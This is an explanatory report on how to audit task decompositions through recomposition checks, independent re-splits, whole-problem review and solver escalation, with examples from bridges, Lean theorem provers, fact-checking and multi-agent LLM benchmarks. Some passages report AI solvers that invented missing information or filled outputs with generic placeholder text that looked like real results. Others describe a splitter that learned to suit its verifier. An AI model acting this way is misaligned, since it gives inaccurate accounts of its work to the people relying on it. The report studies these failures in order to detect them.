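# Auditing task decompositions: recomposition checks, independent re-splits, whole-problem review and escalation by solvers

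## What makes a problem split bad, and why do its solvers not notice?

Task decomposition means dividing a large problem into smaller ones, solving them separately and combining the results. Engineering firms and software teams work this way, and so do many systems built from large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In these systems, one model often writes assignments for other models and combines their results. Developers call a model an agent when it takes actions to complete a task, such as searching the web or editing files.

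The original question is the whole problem someone wants answered, before it is divided. A split, or decomposition, is a list of subtasks and a rule for combining their results into an answer to the original question. The definition includes the rule because a list of sensible subtasks is of little use until someone has worked out how the results fit together. The splitter is the person or AI system that makes the split. A solver is a person or AI system that works on one subtask, usually without seeing the rest.

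People split work because a problem is too big for one worker, several workers in parallel finish sooner, or small pieces are easier to check. With LLMs, splitting can also improve the result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, tested several methods on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One task was to write a story that includes the answers to five trivia questions. The model scored about 50 when it reasoned step by step in a single call, and about 64 when it first made a plan with parallel branches and then carried out each part. On competition mathematics, the same planning method did slightly worse than the single call (48 against 50). It used roughly four times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

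In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the idea of splitting goes back to factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research nonprofit Ought, introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of which also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The researcher Paul Christiano built an alignment proposal, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, around a similar process in which people record their reasoning in small explicit steps and a machine learning system learns to imitate them. In a later tutorial, Ought wrote that the approach is attractive for supervision, since people can inspect explicit steps more easily than a single opaque answer. The project's open question was whether contributors who "don't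 know the big picture" could solve hard problems together, and Ought went on to test people's judgment of single steps in an argument. The narrow view that makes a step easy to check also makes it hard for anyone working on it to notice that it is the wrong step.

### Five ways for a split to go wrong

A town wants to know whether an old bridge can carry a 60-tonne truck next month. The splitter assigns three subtasks. One engineer estimates the strength of the deck, another estimates the strength of the piers, and a surveyor measures the width of the road. Under the combining rule, the truck may cross if all three results are favorable. Even if all three people do flawless work, the answer can be wrong in any of five ways.

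| Split error | What has gone wrong | In the bridge question |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A needed subtask is missing. | The river has washed away the bed around the foundations, and nobody has the job of looking there. |
| Distortion | A subtask asks something other than what the original question needs. | The words "next month" drop out. The engineers assess the bridge at low water, though next month is flood season. |
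| Interface mismatch | One part's output is not what another part takes it to be, such as a different unit or definition. | One person means load per axle and another means total load. |
| Hidden dependence | The combining rule treats results as independent although they share an assumption or source. | The deck and pier estimates both rest on one old drawing. |
| Unsolvable subtask | A subtask is false, contradictory or impossible as stated. | An engineer must report the rating from a load test that nobody ever made. |

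An example with invented numbers shows how an interface mismatch causes harm. Suppose the bridge's deck can bear 70 tonnes spread along its length but only 12 tonnes at any one axle, and the deck engineer reports "70 tonnes". A 60-tonne truck with 14 tonnes on its rear axle passes a check against that figure but cracks the deck. If someone instead reads "12 tonnes" as a limit on total weight, they will waste money by turning away trucks that the bridge could easily carry.

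Hidden dependence matters when the combining rule counts agreement as evidence. Suppose the town will skip a trial crossing if the deck and pier estimates agree on the steel's quality, reasoning that two engineers are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each estimate has a one in ten chance of being wrong about the steel, and the errors are independent, both are wrong one time in a hundred. If both engineers took the steel's quality from the same drawing, and the drawing is wrong one time in ten, both estimates are wrong one time in ten, but the reports look the same as they would if the errors were independent.

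Omission and distortion are detected in different ways. A careful reader can notice the lost "next month" by comparing the question with the subtasks. That comparison won't reveal that erosion was left out, because the original question never mentions the riverbed. Noticing that takes someone who knows what makes old bridges collapse. One error can also lead to another, because a splitter who drops "next month" has lost the best reason to think about the river.

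### Why the solver cannot tell

Suppose two towns have similar bridges. Ashford wants to send a truck across today, at low water, and Brampton wants to send one next month, in flood. Both splitters write the same subtask: "Can the piers carry a 60-tonne truck?" That is a sound assignment for Ashford, but it distorts Brampton's problem because it omits the flood. A pier engineer who sees only that sentence can't tell the towns apart, and so must act the same way in both cases.

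This puts an exact limit on detection. If the engineer objects to the assignment with probability p, they catch Brampton's error with probability p and raise a false alarm about Ashford's sound assignment with the same probability. Being more suspicious raises both probabilities equally. Being more skilled doesn't help either, because skill only improves the engineer's answer to the assignment as written. Researchers in distributed computing, who study machines that each have a partial view of the others, call this kind of reasoning indistinguishability. Attiya (2020), in *CACM paper on Indistinguishability*, points to an article on it written with Sergio Rajsbaum.

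The limit applies to each text separately. An experienced engineer may have learned that assignments without a date are often careless, and may query those more than others. This helps overall, but the engineer still cannot tell Ashford from Brampton. "Text" here includes everything the solver sees, not only the written assignment. An engineer who drives out to measure the deck may notice the bare foundations from the bank, even though the assignment did not mention them.

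Detecting a bad split therefore takes information that the assignment does not contain. A recomposition check tests whether the combined results answer the original question, so it brings in the other parts and the combining rule. It compares the deck engineer's "70 tonnes" with the truck's axle loads. In an independent re-split, somebody who has not seen the split divides the same question again, which adds another reading of the question. A different engineer may well list the foundations, unless both learned from the same checklist. In a whole-problem review, a reviewer is given the original question and can see that "next month" was left out.

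In escalation, a solver tells someone who can change the assignment that the assignment itself may be wrong. The solver draws on knowledge from elsewhere. For example, a pier engineer who has worked on this river knows about the floods and can ask when the truck is due. The question would be unnecessary in Ashford, but it takes only one message, and the reply supplies the fact that the assignment lacked.

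Unsolvable subtasks are a partial exception to this argument. The argument applies only when the same text would have been a sound assignment for some original question. A self-contradictory text wouldn't be sound for any question, so the solver can reject it without knowing what it was for. A request for the results of a load test that never took place is less clear-cut, because the solver must first search for the record and then decide whether its absence means the subtask can't be solved.

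LLMs show the same difference. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, took 100 solvable tasks and made each unsolvable in four ways, for example by adding contradictory constraints or removing necessary information. The right response was to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 80% of the contradictory tasks but only 40% of those with missing information. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%, and all 12 models tested refused the contradictory tasks more often. When information was missing, the models often invented it and carried on. So even the error that is visible from inside often goes unreported, and the solver's output looks like an ordinary result.

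### How often splitting and delegation fail

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in LLM agents, finds across several benchmarks that competence at single steps does not reliably add up to success on the whole task. This can happen because one of the parts failed, or because the parts were fine but the split was bad. Most published counts of failures mix the two.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known count of failures in such systems. Its October 2025 version covers 1,642 runs of seven frameworks, which are software packages for making several LLM agents work together. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework. The team used records of the agents' messages to one another to sort the failures into 14 kinds. None of these is specifically a bad split. The closest, such as failing to ask for clarification,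 concern how an agent handles an assignment, not whether the assignment was right. The paper reports each kind as a share of all failures, not as the chance that a run will fail in that way. Most of the runs also used models from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, well behind those of late 2026. The study does not establish how many of the failures began with the splitter.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests the handover more directly. It simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments, such as IT, human resources and engineering. Each agent could use only its own department's tools, so it had to delegate anything else. The instructions described a business goal and left the agents to work out who should do what. The 300 tasks included opening incident tickets, scheduling meetings and ruling on purchase requests. The researchers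 compared the agents' actions with a reference solution and, for tasks that changed company records, also checked the databases. Of 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, with 62% of tasks correct.

Forty of the tasks were workflows in several parts, and for these Yu and colleagues reported success on the parts and on the whole separately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78% of the subtasks and 50% of the whole tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 69% and 50%, and GPT-5.4 passed 42% and 5%. These gaps are mostly a result of arithmetic, not a measure of bad splitting. If three independent steps each succeed 78% of the time, all three will succeed about 47% of the time. The scoring rules also fail every subtask that comes after a failed one, and they pass a whole task exactly when all its subtasks pass, so the benchmark cannot detect a case in which every part is right and the whole is wrong.

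The more useful evidence comes from the subtasks, where the agents had to divide and delegate work themselves. In the three-part workflows, 77% of attempts were fully correct after one part, 61% after two and 24.5% after three. The last part often required an agent to pass the remaining work to a colleague. Some of those failures had nothing to do with delegation (GPT-5.4 kept entering the wrong calendar identifier), but Yu and colleagues describe three recurring faults in how agents handed work over. They give examples but no counts.

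Sometimes the agent never delegated a required step, which is an omission. Sometimes it delegated a step with too little information. One agent was told to update a help article but did not receive the article's text, and when it asked for the text, the agent that had sent the order had already stopped. Sometimes the order came too early. A testing agent was told to edit a file on a code branch that did not exist yet, which made the subtask unsolvable through no fault of the testing agent. In a related case, a developer agent that lacked the source material for a document filled it with generic text, which anyone later in the process could have mistaken for the real content.

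The agent in charge of help articles had the weakest results of the operational roles. It did considerably better when it started a task than when it received work from others. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the agent's late position and harder operations both played a part. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports a similar problem in a working product, where vague assignments led the solvers to duplicate searches and leave gaps.

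Sun and colleagues provide the most direct figures on errors in the plan itself. Their benchmark has 1,109 tasks in which a model must write out a complete plan before it acts, so execution cannot affect the score. GPT-5 did best, with 74.5% of its plans correct. An LLM grader found that 2.9% of GPT-5's plans left out a required subtask, 6.3% contained a logical fault such as a missing prerequisite, and 16.4% broke an explicit instruction or constraint, which is the benchmark's closest equivalent to losing "next month". The older GPT-4o left out subtasks in 33.5% of its plans and broke constraints in 43.7%. Stronger models have apparently become better at listing the subtasks than at respecting every condition on them. However, the 2.9% figure for omissions may be too low, because the grader worked from reference solutions and would not count a subtask as missing if the reference also lacked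 it.

The share of failures caused by planning depends heavily on the kind of task. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, gradually lengthening the tasks. Planning errors, especially faulty sub-plans, became prominent as the tasks grew. In one example, an agent planned to stack blocks before clearing space for them. The planning-error category also includes choosing a wrong next action, so it covers more than bad splits.

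By contrast, *Multi²* (2026) found that few failures came from bad splitting. One model set sub-goals and another carried them out in a simulated household called ALFWorld. Faulty sub-goals accounted for only 2 of 54 failed attempts on familiar kinds of task and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues tested small models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, a larger solver improved accuracy much more than a larger splitter did. However, household chores and textbook problems are short and their parts are fairly obvious, so a splitter has few chances to go wrong. Such counts may also be too low, for a reason that follows from the bridge example. When a solver fails at a badly chosen subtask, the record shows a solver failing, and whoever assigns the blame has to know the original question to see that the mistake came earlier.

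## Can a split be checked before anyone works on the parts?

A split can be tested before any solver starts by asking whether correct results for every subtask would together answer the original question. This is one way to avoid blaming solvers for the splitter's mistakes. An error found at this stage wastes only the time spent on planning.

### Three conditions for a sound split

Requirements engineers work out what a system has to do before anyone builds it. Much of their work consists of breaking a broad goal into narrower ones that a single person or component can meet. In 1996 Robert Darimont and Axel van Lamsweerde, who were developing a method called KAOS, defined exactly when such a breakdown is sound. Let G be the parent goal, G₁ to Gₙ the subgoals, and D the known facts about the domain. The definition has three conditions:

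- Entailment: G₁ to Gₙ, together with D, logically imply G.
- Consistency: G₁ to Gₙ and D do not contradict one another.
- Minimality: without any one of the subgoals, the rest and D no longer imply G.

The second condition is needed because a contradiction implies every statement. Without it, a split that required the deck to be both dry and flooded would count as a valid plan for crossing the bridge.

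In the bridge question, G is that the truck crosses safely next month. Suppose D includes the fact that a bridge holds if its deck, piers and foundations all hold. The town's split covers the deck, the piers and the width of the road, but not the foundations, so the argument for G can't be completed, and a checker can see this before anyone has measured anything. The checker can also see that "next month" was lost, because the pier subgoal is about low water, G is about flood season, and no fact in D connects the two.

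Consistency would matter if the town added conditions on the crossing. Suppose the truck must stay below 5 km/h to limit vibration and must also clear the 100-metre span within 30 seconds. At 5 km/h the crossing takes 72 seconds, so no driver can meet both conditions. The split would fail minimality if trucks of the same width already used the bridge every day, because D alone would then show that the road is wide enough, making the surveyor's part unnecessary.

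All of this depends on what is in D. A splitter who believes that a bridge holds whenever its deck and piers hold will write that into D as a fact, and the faulty split will pass. Hidden dependence can be missed in the same way, because the town's plan to skip the trial crossing follows once D includes the premise that the two engineers' errors are independent. The entailment condition makes the splitter write such assumptions down, where a reader can reject the false ones, but that reader still has to know about rivers and old bridges.

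Safety engineers have a less formal version of the same idea. They write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In their 2020 manifesto for an approach called Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby require the writer of a case to give evidence for the subclaims and also to explain, at each step, why the subclaims together establish the claim. For the bridge, the splitter would have to complete the sentence "the truck can cross if the deck and piers hold and the road is wide enough, because...". An honest answer would have to state that nothing else can bring a bridge down, which few engineers would agree to sign.

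A fluent justification can still be wrong, and checking one takes judgment. A machine can check one only where people write out every premise in a formal language, as they now do in parts of mathematics.

### How Lean checks a split

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks every logical step of a mathematical proof. Its users build on Mathlib, a large shared library of proved results, which serves as D. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and the compiler then provisionally accepts the statement and checks the rest of the code.

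This lets people test a split in advance. Suppose someone wants to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n. They state the theorem, then two lemmas (smaller results used along the way): 2 divides n³ − n, and 3 divides n³ − n. They write "sorry" in place of each lemma's proof. Next they write the main proof, where they argue that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6, because 2 and 3 have no common factor. Finally they compile the whole file, which mathematicians call a proof sketch. If it compiles, proving the two lemmas will finish the theorem. In this report's terms, the lemmas are the subtasks and the main proof is the combining rule.

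| Lemmas in the sketch | Does it compile? | Are the lemmas true? | Verdict on the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 divides n³ − n; 3 divides n³ − n | Yes | Yes | Sound |
| 2 divides n³ − n | No | Yes | An omission, which the compiler catches |
| 12 divides n³ − n | Yes | No: for n = 2, n³ − n is 6 | An unsolvable subtask, which the compiler misses |
| The first two, plus "5 divides n⁵ − n" | Yes | Yes | Sound, but the third lemma is wasted work |
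| 6 divides n³ − n | Yes | Yes | Useless, since the one lemma is the whole theorem |

The third row passes because any number divisible by 12 is also divisible by 6. The main proof is correct, but it depends on a lemma that can't be proved.

In the second row, the compiler rejects the particular argument from "divisible by 2" to "divisible by 6". The theorem itself is true and follows from arithmetic alone, so an author could get the file to compile by proving the entire theorem inside the main proof and leaving the lemma unused. Lean therefore tests the argument that the splitter supplies, and for true theorems minimality has to be a practical rule that the main proof uses each lemma.

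In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built all three conditions into a system that proves computer programs correct. Their model proposes lemmas together with a proof that the lemmas imply the goal. Lean must accept that proof, and the proof must use every lemma. A tool called quickcheck then tries each lemma on random inputs and rejects the split if it finds a counterexample. The team shows why this second test is necessary with a lemma stating that a list is empty and also has more than zero elements, a contradiction from which Lean can derive any goal.

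Random testing works well on errors like the one in the third row. The statement about 12 fails for n = 2, 6, 10 and every fourth number after that, so ten random values would all miss the error only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Random testing would probably not catch a lemma that fails for one input in a million.

Li and colleagues also found that, across three sets of programming tasks, Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of attempted splits because the proof from lemmas to goal failed. Some of those proofs may have been clumsy and the lemmas adequate, so these figures are upper limits on how often the lemmas fell short. Separately, quickcheck found at least one false lemma in 32% to 46% of complete runs. A run contains many lemmas, so the share of lemmas that are false can be much lower. For example, if each of 12 lemmas independently has a 4% chance of being false, 39% of runs will contain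 a false one.

A split can pass every logical test and still make the problem no easier, as the last row of the table shows. Li and colleagues therefore also measure difficulty, d, by counting the logical and computational operations in a statement. In one of their examples, the goal has d = 18 and its two lemmas have d = 7 and d = 8. They combine the lemmas' values into a number close to the larger one, T·log(e^(7/T) + e^(8/T)), where T is a smoothing setting. With T = 1, chosen here for illustration, this gives 8.3. The split's score is the fraction by which difficulty has fallen, 1 − 8.3/18 = 0.54, or zero if the split fails any of the logical tests.

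An unnormalized version of this score predicted quite well which problems the system would solve. On one benchmark, a randomly chosen solved problem had a better score than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 90% of the time. Part of this must come from the problems rather than the splits, because the unnormalized score measures remaining difficulty, which is low for easy problems however they are split. Changing the splitter while keeping the same solver gives cleaner evidence of the split's effect. With the team's own model proving the lemmas, success rose from 59% to 69% when that model also replaced GPT-5.2-Pro as the splitter.

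### How theorem provers audit their sketches

ByteDance released a more elaborate audit in December 2025, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025). One model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, a second turns it into a Lean sketch, and a third proves the lemmas. Most of the auditing happens while the second model, the splitter, is being trained.

During training, an LLM checks each lemma separately. It can use the rest of the sketch only to look up unfamiliar symbols, and is told to ignore the other lemmas because they may be false. It must try both to prove the lemma and to find a counterexample. A single false lemma makes the whole sketch fail. Chen and colleagues do this step in ordinary mathematical language because they found it took less compute than searching for a formal disproof.

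Another LLM call then judges the sketch as a plan. It rejects lemmas that are trivial, that restate the theorem, or that use a variable without introducing it. It also rejects what the team calls proof by delegation, a disguised form of the case in the last row of the table. A sketch may list several reasonable lemmas and then pass them all to a final lemma that states the original theorem and has "sorry" as its proof. The file compiles and looks like a plan, but the combining rule is itself an unsolved subtask that contains all the difficulty the split was meant to reduce.

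A sketch that survives gets a quality score, based on how well it follows the informal proof and how much its lemmas simplify the search. The judge multiplies this score by the share of valid lemmas that the main proof actually uses, so a sketch with two idle lemmas out of four loses half its score. The training reward R combines everything into one rule:

R = 1 if N ≥ 3, S_FL ≥ 0 and S_NL ≥ 0.7; otherwise R = −1.

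Here N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is the result of Lean's check and S_NL is the quality score, which is −1 if any lemma is false. The sound split of "6 divides n³ − n" gets a score of −1 under this rule because it has only two lemmas. Requiring three lemmas is a reasonable way to push a model to split hard theorems finely, but the number of lemmas doesn't determine whether a split is correct.

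When the finished system works on a new theorem, the prover tries both to prove and to disprove each lemma. If it manages neither within its budget, the system splits that lemma again. If it disproves the lemma, the system revises the sketch. A solver given an impossible subtask can therefore send it back to the splitter with proof that it is impossible.

Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the main North American undergraduate mathematics competition, and 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 contest within nine hours. The prover working alone, without sketches, solved 359 of the PutnamBench problems but used far less computing time, so the gap reflects extra computation as well as splitting and auditing.

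Hilbert, a system from Apple and the University of California San Diego, checks in a different order (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, *HILBERT*, 2025). It first counts the subgoals in the sketch to make sure that it has extracted each one as a separate statement. It then uses Lean to confirm that the extracted statements would together prove the theorem if they were true. Next, a small prover makes four attempts to prove each subgoal. A larger model looks for errors only in the subgoals that remain unproved, and if it finds a flaw, Hilbert revises the sketch. Common flaws include missing conditions and errors caused by peculiarities of Lean's number types. Hilbert solved 462 of the 660 PutnamBench problems.

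*MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) creates splits from failed proofs. A model writes a complete Lean proof, which usually contains errors. A tool then finds the innermost broken step, replaces it with "sorry" and recompiles, repeating this until the file compiles. The remaining gaps become the subtasks. Such a split automatically satisfies the entailment condition, because the compiler has already accepted everything around the gaps.

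The gaps can still be impossible to fill. In one Putnam problem, a gap called for a proof that y(π − y)/π ≤ 2y/π for every y between 0 and π/2. A verifying model tried y = 0.5, found 0.42 on the left and 0.32 on the right, and sent the system back to rewrite the surrounding proof. In another case, the agent had set up a proof by induction with too weak a hypothesis. Filling in individual steps could not have fixed this, so the system had to rebuild the whole structure.

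The model also has to turn a gap into a self-contained statement before a solver can work on it alone, which can distort it. The model must decide which surrounding assumptions to include, much as the town's splitter had to decide whether the pier engineer needed to hear about next month. If the model adds an assumption that the main proof cannot supply, the pieces won't fit together and Lean will reject them. If it drops an assumption, the lemma claims more than the main proof needs, so the pieces will fit even though the lemma may be false.

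Qiu and colleagues' checks flagged 3.1% of subgoals on Putnam 2025 as badly extracted and 1.2% as logically unsound. On ProverBench, a set of textbook and competition theorems, they flagged 1.9% and 7.1%, respectively. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the proofs and checked the subgoals, so the checks may have missed some of its errors. MechMath solved 11 of the 12 Putnam 2025 problems at an average cost of $18.50 each. Hilbert solved one when the team ran it on the same problems with the same model and budget.

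An undetected false lemma wastes time in all of these systems, but it can't lead to a false theorem, because Lean won't accept a proof as complete while it still contains a "sorry". Ordinary delegation in plain English has no such safeguard, so a solver given an impossible subtask can make up a result, as LLMs often did when Sun and colleagues removed necessary information from their tasks.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

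All of these checks take the top statement as given. If that statement differs from the original question, the lemmas can all be true and imply the statement, and the final proof can be valid but not answer the question.

Small slips can cause this. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative values, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose someone types n − n³ instead of n³ − n. With ordinary integers this would only change the sign, which doesn't affect divisibility by 6. With natural numbers, n − n³ is 0 for every n. Every positive number divides 0, so Lean would accept a proof that 6 divides n − n³, but also a proof that 17 does. Other operations have similar default values. For example, Lean usually gives 0 for a division by zero and for an infinite sum that doesn't converge.

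*Seed-Prover 1.5* ran into this problem with the Erdős problems, mathematical questions posed by Paul Erdős, many of them open for decades. The team took formal versions from a public project and from its own experts, and removed some that it knew to be wrong. It lists 15 problems that the system solved and leaves out others where the system proved only a trivial or simplified version because the formal statement was mistaken. The system's prompts included a catalog of Lean's default values for auditing lemmas, but that audit tests whether a lemma is true, so it does not catch a theorem that is true but accidentally easy.

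Mistakes in the other direction are much easier to notice. When a mistake makes the top statement false, the prover gets stuck or finds a counterexample. Qiu and colleagues found four such errors among 40 number theory problems in ProverBench. One statement concerned the odd divisors of 5x² + 1 but never said that the divisors were positive, so −1 was a counterexample. Another gave a remainder as 4 when it should have been 2. Li and colleagues found counterexamples to 47 of their 427 programming tasks. These counts can't include statements that a mistake made too easy, because those are counted as successes.

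Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, describe a larger project in which a team of LLM agents translated a theorem of quantum physics into Lean and proved it. The theorem concerns matrix-product states, a compact way to describe a chain of quantum particles, and establishes when two descriptions give the same states. Early on, the agents assumed that the descriptions met two normalization conditions at once, though most descriptions cannot. The resulting theorem was correct but covered a much smaller class of cases than intended, and the agents built many later lemmas on it. They also replaced a comparison of chains of every finite length with a statement about what happens as the length grows without limit.

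Lean accepted this work despite its errors, which the researchers found by reading a blueprint that the agents kept. This document set out every definition and theorem in readable mathematics, with links to the code, and was practical to review, unlike the roughly 62,000 lines of Lean. Over six rounds of review, the researchers pointed out which statements were wrong and left the repairs to the agents. They concluded that enforcing the intended meaning had become the main bottleneck in large projects of this kind, ahead of proving individual lemmas. They also set up an automated reviewer to check that no Lean theorem assumes more than the published source does.

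### Splits in ordinary language

Most assignments are in plain language, which a compiler can't check for entailment, so a person or a model has to judge whether the parts cover the whole. Some of the best measurements of how well this works come from automated fact-checking systems, which split a sentence into separate claims, look for evidence on each one, and combine the verdicts.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five criteria for splitting a sentence into claims. Each claim should be something that evidence can confirm or refute, follow from the sentence, make sense on its own, and be about as detailed as the verifying model can handle. Together, the claims should cover every checkable fact in the sentence.

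Two of these criteria correspond to KAOS's entailment condition, which requires the parts to imply the whole. Coverage is the fact-checkers' version of that condition. They use the word "entailment" for the reverse, that the whole implies each part, which stops the splitter from inventing claims. For example, a splitter might divide "The 1968 flood damaged the piers, so the town closed the bridge to trucks" into three claims: there was a flood in 1968, it damaged the piers, and the town closed the bridge to trucks. All three follow from the sentence, but they would also be true if the town had closed the bridge because of noise, so the split has lost the causal link. To prevent this, Magomere and colleagues have their model list causal, temporal and other relations before it writes any claims.

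Human judges can apply criteria like these fairly consistently, but they sometimes disagree even about how well a single sentence has been split. Three of the researchers, who didn't know which method had produced which split, rated the claims from 429 sentences on five similar criteria. All three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the criterion. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.5 to 0.88.

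A method can also score high on completeness by producing many redundant claims. FActScore, a widely used method, was rated high on completeness but close to zero on uniqueness, because so many of its claims overlapped or were empty (one stated that a particular date is a date). It averaged 23 claims per input, against 8 for the method of Magomere and colleagues, and its final verdicts were less accurate, with an F1 score of 65.5 against 71.8 out of 100. Minimality therefore matters for accuracy when each extra part gives the verifier another chance to make an error.

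Splitting too little also causes errors. A method that split each input into fewer than two claims on average detected only 8% of the unsupported answers in a set of long chatbot responses. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, and a verifier that checks them in one or two large pieces easily misses the false ones.

A splitter can apparently learn to suit one particular verifier without producing good splits, which is a reason to examine the split itself even when the final verdicts look right. Magomere and colleagues trained a small model as a splitter, rewarding it only for correct formatting and accurate verdicts. It went from producing 2.0 claims per sentence to 1.5. Its F1 score rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on the kind of text it had trained on but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on a different dataset. Adding worked examples and a checklist of split quality recovered most of that loss.

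In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks LLM answers to veterinary questions against the sources the answers cite. To count errors, they read the claims that a model had extracted from 120 randomly chosen passages, most of them about a sentence long. Eleven passages had a problem. In five, the meaning had shifted slightly. Three were not fully split, two produced claims with an unexplained reference such as a pronoun, and one produced uninformative claims. They found no invented claims and no omissions.

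To see whether the errors mattered, they corrected the 11 splits by hand and reran the rest of the system. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.07 for those passages and 0.006 across the whole sample. This is reassuring about averages but less so about any single answer, where a slight shift in meaning could affect a drug dose. Finding no omissions in 120 passages is also compatible with a true omission rate of up to about 2.5%. Other splitters do worse on medical text, and Kartáč and colleagues cite earlier work that found two of them frequently left out claims.

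These low error rates probably don't carry over to problems like the bridge. A reviewer checking whether a set of claims covers a sentence only has to read carefully, because anything missing from the claims is in the sentence. The town's question doesn't mention the riverbed, so comparing the question with its parts can't reveal that the riverbed was left out.

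## How can the assembled answer be tested against the original question?

Once the solvers have finished, a checker can see the units each solver used, the sources they relied on and the figures they reached, none of which were in the plan. The checker can also try the whole method on cases with known answers, which may reveal a missing subtask even though nothing in the original question suggests it.

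A recomposition check at this stage has four steps. Suppose the deck engineer reports "70 tonnes", the pier engineer reports "80 tonnes at low water", and the surveyor finds the road wide enough.

1. Reconcile units, definitions and assumptions. The checker asks what each figure means and where it came from. The 70 tonnes turns out to apply to a load spread along the deck, with a limit of 12 tonnes on any axle, so using it as a simple weight limit would be an interface mismatch. Both engineers took the steel's quality from one old drawing, which is a hidden dependence.
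2. Apply the combining rule to the actual figures. The truck has 14 tonnes on its rear axle, so the deck fails. If an engineer was told to report a load test that nobody ever made, the rule has a blank where the rating should be, which exposes an unsolvable subtask. An invented rating would fill the blank, so step 1 has to include asking for the test record.
3. Test the method on cases with known answers. The checker applies the same three subtasks to a bridge that has carried heavy trucks for years and to one that collapsed in a flood. If the method approves the collapsed bridge, the split may have an omission.
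4. Reread the original question and ask whether the result answers it. The town asked about next month, in flood season, and the pier figure is for low water. This exposes the distortion.

The third step can reveal an omission to a checker who knows nothing about rivers, but only if the cases include a flooded bridge. A hundred safe crossings in dry weather would not reveal that the foundations had been left out.

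### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999, NASA lost a Mars weather satellite because of an error that the first step is meant to catch. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters, which pushed it slightly off course. Ground software calculated each push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to estimate the spacecraft's path.

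According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the file gave the pushes in pound-seconds, but the navigators assumed it followed the written specification, which required newton-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so a push of 445 newton-seconds appeared as 100. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the errors built up over nine months. The spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point. The board later estimated that the actual altitude was 57 km, below the minimum survivable altitude of about 80 km.

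The board found no sign that anyone had tested this ground software from end to end, and it could not tell whether an independent team had verified it. Engineers had either not finished checking the interfaces between ground systems or had not checked them rigorously enough. In its second report (NASA, 2000), the board added that checks of the software module and of the navigation algorithms had both missed the error.

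The spacecraft's own software calculated the effect of each firing in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, so a known answer was available, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. The board thought an early comparison with tracking data might have uncovered the problem.

There were also warning signs. Formatting errors made the file unusable for the first four months. Within about a week of first using it, in April 1999, the navigators could see that it understated the pushes. They could not easily tell by how much, because most of each push was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and Doppler measurements show only motion along that line. Estimates based on Doppler data alone repeatedly placed the spacecraft closer to Mars than other estimates did, and nobody resolved the disagreement. The team discussed it by e-mail instead of filing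 a formal anomaly report, which would have required follow-up. An hour before arrival, the estimated closest approach had fallen to 110 km. The team discussed an emergency maneuver to raise it but had not prepared one, and the spacecraft flew on as planned.

### VeriMAP: tests for every subtask

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the splitter writes tests along with the subtasks. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are instructions for an LLM judge, such as checking that a summary mentions certain facts. The solvers never see the original question. Each subtask has named inputs and outputs in a fixed format, which reduces the risk of interface mismatches.

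A result must pass every test before the next solver can use it. If it fails, the solver tries again with an explanation of the failure. After three failed attempts, the splitter receives a record of what happened and writes a new plan, and work restarts from the beginning. The system allows up to five rounds.

The main experiments used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 as the splitter and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the solver. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five benchmarks. The generic checker is an LLM that compares each result with its instructions, without using tests from the splitter.

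| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 working alone | Split, no checks | Split, generic checker | VeriMAP, no second attempts | Full VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 93.6 |
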